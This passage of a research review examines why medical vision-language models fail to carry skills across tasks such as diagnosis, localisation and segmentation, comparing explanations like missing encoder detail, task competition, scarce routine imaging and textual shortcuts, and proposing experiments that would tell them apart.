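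The features contain enough information to identify common diagnoses. A linear classifier trained on LLaVA-Med's features was right on 96% of the pneumonia X-rays, while McLaughlin and colleagues found that the whole model did no better than chance when asked about pneumonia. The classifier had the advantage of training on thousands of labelled examples, and the two tests may have used different X-rays, but a gap this large suggests that the model often fails to use information from its encoder.

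Low scores are harder to interpret. On grading eye disease, the best encoder reached only 61, even though it had already trained on that dataset. Its features may lack the necessary detail, or fewer than 1,000 training images may be too few for a linear classifier to find it. Takeda and Sakai tested only features of the image as a whole, so their results can't show whether the encoders retain a lesion's position.

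OpenMedQ provides evidence that an encoder's skill can carry over. Gulluk and colleagues trained the medical encoder BiomedCLIP further as part of their full model, mostly on captions, reports and questions, then fine-tuned it separately on eight classification datasets. Its average macro F1 was 0.757, compared with 0.745 for the original BiomedCLIP and 0.616 for an encoder trained from scratch. This shows that earlier training helps a lot with new datasets, but OpenMedQ's training added only 0.012.

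This is limited evidence against missing detail as an explanation. Gulluk and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder on each dataset, so it could have learned details it previously lacked. All eight tests were also classification tasks. The researchers say the model had not seen these datasets, but its training data included OmniMedVQA, which was built from classification datasets, so some of the images may not have been new.

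A more direct test would keep the encoder frozen and train a small network to predict the box from the encoder's vectors for each part of the image. If the network draws good boxes where the full model fails, the vectors contain the necessary detail. If the network fails even with plenty of labelled boxes, but succeeds with another encoder, the original encoder's vectors probably lack that detail.

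### Recognising a finding without being able to show where it is

Most vision-language models write a box as text, for example "[112, 340, 298, 512]" for its left, top, right and bottom edges. Standard training treats these digits like words, so a number that is close but not exact gets no credit. Scoring can also count a close box as a miss. If a box 100 pixels wide and 100 high is the right size but 40 pixels too far to one side, its IoU is 60/140, or 0.43, which is below the usual threshold of 0.5.

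The choice of coordinates can make detection even harder. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Mixture-of-LoRA for Multi-Task Medical Vision-Language Learning*, resized every image to 896 by 896 pixels but asked the model for coordinates in the original image. Unless the prompt gives the original size, the model lacks the information it needs to scale the coordinates correctly. All 175 of its detection answers on the public validation set were in a readable format, but its F1 was only 0.27. Checking the format would not detect errors of scale.

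A mask can cover many thousands of pixels, far too many to write out. Instead, the language model produces a special marker, and a separate decoder turns the vector behind that marker into a mask. In a common design, the decoder compares this vector $\mathbf{q}$ with a vector $\mathbf{f}_p$ for each pixel $p$:

$$\hat{M}_p = \sigma(\mathbf{f}_p \cdot \mathbf{q})$$

Here $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the pixel belongs to the region.

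*MEDSIGHT* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) improved both the input and the output of this process. Its model receives 20 extra vectors that describe regions of the image, and it can write any of 576 region codes instead of a single marker. One code, for example, mostly stands for the liver on abdominal CT. A decoder turns each code into a mask, and a box can be drawn around the mask. The final training stage used 72,000 examples, the figure emphasised in the abstract, but earlier stages used 647,000 image–text pairs and a large collection of masks.

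The model was tested on DiagSeg, a set of 1,655 questions that ask for a diagnosis and then a mask. Masks are scored with Dice, which is twice the area that two masks share, divided by the sum of their areas. The table shows the results with parts of the system removed or simplified.

| Version | VQA-RAD, closed | DiagSeg, diagnosis | DiagSeg, masks (Dice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 79.9 | 58.9 | 69.9 |
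| No region vectors in the input | 72.8 | 54.4 | 59.2 |
| Region vectors from a simpler module | 76.0 | 56.6 | 63.8 |
| No training stage linking codes to masks | 74.0 | 58.7 | 59.4 |

The last row fits the idea that expressing a location is a separate skill. Without the stage that linked codes to masks, the model diagnosed the DiagSeg images almost as well, but its mask score fell by more than 10 points. Increasing the number of codes per modality from 8 to 64 also affected mainly the mask score, which rose from 67.9 to 71.4 while the diagnosis score stayed at about 59.

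The region vectors also improved diagnosis by 4.5 points. Learning to outline regions may help a model name them, but the module that produces the vectors was also trained to label each region, so the gain may come from that extra training. Chang and colleagues do not include a version trained only on comprehension or only on segmentation, so the benefit of combining the two remains unknown.

Even with a decoder built for locating targets, the model often failed to find them in unfamiliar data. DiagSeg comes from the same source datasets as the training masks. On two other collections, with 100 test images from each, the model's boxes had an average IoU of only 0.14 and 0.16, though the four other models tested did worse.

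The scores on MMBU suggest that how well a model can express its answer matters for frontier models too, since Claude Opus 5.5 picked the right box much more often than it wrote an acceptable one. But choosing is also easier because the options narrow the search and allow lucky guesses. Changing the form of the answer seems to help less with diagnosis. When McLaughlin and colleagues let models describe an image freely, most of the apparent gain came from fewer refusals.

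An experimenter could teach a model to write bounding boxes using only everyday photographs, then test it on lesions. If its lesion boxes improve greatly, the model could already find lesions and lacked only a way to express their locations. If it writes good boxes for cars and dogs but not for lesions, it probably has trouble finding lesions.

### Competition between tasks for the same weights

During training, each batch of examples produces a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change every weight to reduce the error. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients (of the training errors $L_1$ and $L_2$) for two tasks that share the same weights. A small training step of size $\eta$ on both tasks changes the error on the first by about

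$$\Delta L_1 \approx -\eta \, g_1 \cdot (g_1 + g_2)$$

Suppose a model with two weights has a gradient of (1, 1) for classification and (−4, 1) for detection. The gradients sum to (−3, 2). A gradient descent step on this sum, with a small learning rate η, reduces the detection error by about 14η but increases the classification error by about η, because detection has the larger gradient and moves the first weight in the opposite direction.

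If conflicts between tasks during training explain the failures, a model trained on one task alone should do that task better than a jointly trained model, given the same examples and number of steps. Giving each task its own weights should also remove the harm. Such conflicts mainly explain why a model does badly on tasks it was trained on. They can explain failure on a withheld task only if training damaged a skill the model already had.

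LoRA is a common way to give tasks their own weights. It freezes the model and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Using MedGemma 1.5 on six tasks, Chen and colleagues compared one adapter shared by all tasks, a separate adapter for each task, and a shared adapter combined with the separate ones. They then froze the shared adapter in the combined version and trained each task's own adapter for another three to eight passes through its data.

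| Task and measure | Shared | Separate | Combined | Combined, then extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, public set | 0.555 | 0.598 | 0.565 | 0.565 |
| Classification, hidden set | 0.783 | 0.757 | 0.868 | 0.868 |
| Several labels per image, public set | 0.608 | 0.589 | 0.603 | 0.594 |
| Several labels per image, hidden set | 0.445 | 0.448 | 0.421 | 0.492 |
| Detection, F1 | 0.201 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.273 |
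| Report writing | 0.856 | 0.870 | 0.863 | 0.868 |
| Measurement, average error (lower is better) | 15.5 | 15.1 | 13.0 | 12.9 |
| Cell counting, average error (lower is better) | 276 | 287 | 279 | 256 |

Separate adapters beat the shared one on only four of the eight measures. If competition between tasks were the main problem, they should have done better on nearly every task. Detection did much worse with its own adapter than with the shared one, which suggests that it benefited from training on the other tasks. Its own adapter may also have had too few training steps, since it learned only from detection examples.

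Chen and colleagues suggest that negative transfer may explain the combined version's weaker detection score. But the version that shares all its adapter weights had the best detection score of the three, which suggests otherwise. Extra training then doubled the combined version's score, but the shared adapter was not trained for as long, so the gain could simply reflect longer training. Chen and colleagues also inferred competition between tasks from scores, without measuring gradients. The final model's detection F1 was 0.27 on the public validation set and 0.79 on the official test set, a much larger difference than those between adapters.

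In *Expandable Modality Experts for Medical Vision–Language Learning*, Bappy, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated weights by modality instead of task. Their model matches images with text and does not write answers. Every image goes through shared weights and an "expert", a set of weights used only for its modality. When trained on the same data and schedule, the version with experts did better than the version without them on 15 of 18 benchmarks. Its accuracy was 4.3 points higher on average without fine-tuning and 2.0 points higher with a simple classifier trained on its features. Less competition between modalities could explain this, but so could the additional weights, as the researchers acknowledge.

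To measure forgetting, they also trained four existing models with LoRA, first on 20,000 pairs of eye photographs and text, then on 16,000 pairs of optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans and text. OCT scans show cross-sections of the retina. The score is the average share of searches that find the matching text or image.

| Model | Gain on eye photographs | Later loss on eye photographs | Gain on OCT |
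|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 14.0 | 9.9 | 11.6 |
| BIOMEDICA | 15.5 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| ConceptCLIP | 13.8 | 5.3 | 9.0 |
| UniMed-CLIP | 11.7 | 15.3 | 10.5 |
| Modality experts | 15.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 |

This is much clearer evidence that training on one modality can damage performance on another. UniMed-CLIP lost more on eye photographs than it had gained, although both modalities show the retina. The model with experts was guaranteed to lose nothing because Bappy and colleagues froze all the weights that its earlier modalities used. Freezing them also prevents the new data from improving performance on the old modalities. The model's final OCT score was 13.6%, compared with 15.5 to 15.9% for the others.

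Training on one modality after another is more likely to erode earlier skills than training on a mix, because the later stages include no examples from the earlier ones. Mixing can improve performance, as it did in the Med-MAT pilot study, though that study used far more data. Competition between skills is therefore a risk, especially when developers add them one at a time, but there is only weak evidence that it explains most failures of transfer.

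An experimenter could isolate the effect of competition between tasks by comparing shared and separate adapters, with the same number of active weights and the same number of training steps for each task, and recording the angle between the tasks' gradients. If competition is the cause, the tasks whose gradients conflict most should gain the most from separate adapters.

### Too little routine clinical imaging in public data

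Developers who rely on public data mostly use research datasets and figures from journal articles. Takeda and Sakai point out that public MRI datasets with diagnostic labels are scarce. A hospital's brain MRI study can contain hundreds of slices across several scans, and its report may describe a tumour, an old operation and a blocked sinus. A model that has seen few such studies might do badly on every task that uses them. If this is the problem, adding routine scans to the training data should help with all these tasks, even without new examples of each task.

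In *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested what a model can learn from routine data by building Neuro-VL from about 912,000 MRI and CT studies of the head and neck. The studies came from the University of Michigan's health system, each with a radiologist's report. The encoder learned from summaries of the reports. Models from the GPT-5 family then used the reports to write 740,000 training examples, mostly questions and answers.

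Neuro-VL did well on all the main tasks, though its language model has only 8 billion parameters. The researchers compared it with two general models, GPT-5.4 (from March 2026) and the open model Gemma 4, on 31,975 closed questions about location, appearance and diagnosis, grouped into 17 combinations of task and data source. Neuro-VL beat both models on 16 of the 17, with average leads of 15.9 points over GPT-5.4 and 16.9 over Gemma 4. An AI judge preferred Neuro-VL's reports 2.4 times as often as GPT-5.4's. The judge agreed fairly well with three experts (a tau of 0.55, compared with 0.64 between the experts).

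The test included 24 public datasets, so the results are good evidence that Neuro-VL's skills carry over to scans from other hospitals and countries. They are much weaker evidence of transfer between tasks, because the training covered each of the main tasks. Radiology reports state what a finding is, where it is and what it looks like, and the training examples drew on all of this. The reports also often give measurements, so the model could learn from them to estimate tumour dimensions, which it did with average errors of 7 to 9 mm. The location questions asked for the name of a brain region, so the high scores don't show that the model could draw a box around a finding.

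One part of Zhao and colleagues' work comes closer to testing transfer. The first version of Neuro-VL was trained on single studies. They then trained it on 230,000 examples that compare a current study with an earlier one, mixed with an equal number of single-study examples. Its scores on comparisons improved, so its skill at reading single studies had not fully carried over to comparing them. Its single-study scores stayed about the same, which shows that a model can learn a related task without losing earlier skills.

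The size of Neuro-VL's lead can't be attributed to routine data alone. Its encoder processes whole studies as three-dimensional scans, and the general models had no comparable training on brain images. Models from the GPT-5 family also wrote the test questions for the datasets that came with reports, so Neuro-VL may have been more familiar with the style of those questions. The questions for the other public datasets came from diagnostic labels and lesion outlines, so the results on those datasets are more convincing.

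Training four versions of one model could distinguish transfer from coverage of the task in the training data. Two versions would train on public images and two on the same number of routine scans, and only one version in each pair would also train on questions about location. If routine scans improve location scores even without those questions, some of the skill learned from the scans has transferred. The experimenter would also have to remove locations from the reports, because a phrase like "a mass in the left frontal lobe" would itself train the model to locate things.

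### Learning from the wording instead of the image

Training rewards a correct answer however the model arrives at it. If a question's wording gives away the answer, a model can reduce its error by learning the wording and may learn little about the image. It will then do badly on a new task that requires the image. If this explanation is right, scores on the familiar task will barely fall when the image is removed but will fall sharply when the wording or the options change.

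A text-only model beat every frontier model on a chest X-ray benchmark, which shows how much a model can learn from wording. GPT-5's scores also changed greatly when researchers replaced the wrong options. Early versions of Zhao and colleagues' Neuro-VL were sensitive to how evaluators phrased questions and options, so the team trained the model to describe the findings on specific scans before answering. They report that this improved results on outside data.

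Neuro-VL's training also included examples in which the question made a false assumption and the correct answer challenged it. On 320 normal scans, Neuro-VL avoided inventing a serious finding 96.1% of the time when the question was neutral and 95.6% when the question assumed there was one. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 87.7% to 64.1%. Training can evidently make a model rely less on the question's wording, although Neuro-VL's training included very similar questions.

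Shortcuts can also be in the image. In Takeda and Sakai's breast ultrasound data, some images had words such as "Breast" or "Axilla" printed on them, and a classifier focused on these words. Takeda and Sakai write in their abstract that general models are particularly vulnerable to this, but their detailed results show no significant difference between general and medical models. An image-removal test would miss this kind of shortcut because it also removes the printed words.

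Textual shortcuts can't explain every failure. Models scored close to chance on MMBU's closed questions when they weren't given the images, so their scores with images must mostly reflect some use of the images. Yet models that were good at naming things were often poor at locating them. To measure how much shortcuts limit transfer, an experimenter could train one copy of a model on ordinary questions and another on the same images with questions whose wording gives no clue to the answer. If shortcuts are the problem, the second copy should do better on a withheld task that needs the image.

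### What each explanation predicts

These explanations can all be true of the same model. For example, a shortage of routine scans could be why an encoder never learned to keep a certain detail. For a model that names effusions well but can't draw boxes around them, the table shows what we would expect to see if each explanation were the only cause.

| Explanation | Small network predicts boxes from the frozen encoder | Model chooses between marked boxes | Boxes get their own weights, with equal training | Naming score without the image |
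|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing detail in the features | Fails | Fails | No improvement | Falls to chance |
| Inability to express location | Succeeds | Succeeds | Little improvement | Falls to chance |
| Competition between tasks | Succeeds if the encoder was frozen during training | Improves only if choosing was not affected too | Large improvement | Falls to chance |
| Too little routine imaging | Works better on public images than on routine scans | Same pattern | Little improvement | Falls to chance |
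| Textual shortcuts | Can succeed, because the encoder may be sound | Fails unless the options give clues | Little improvement | Stays high |
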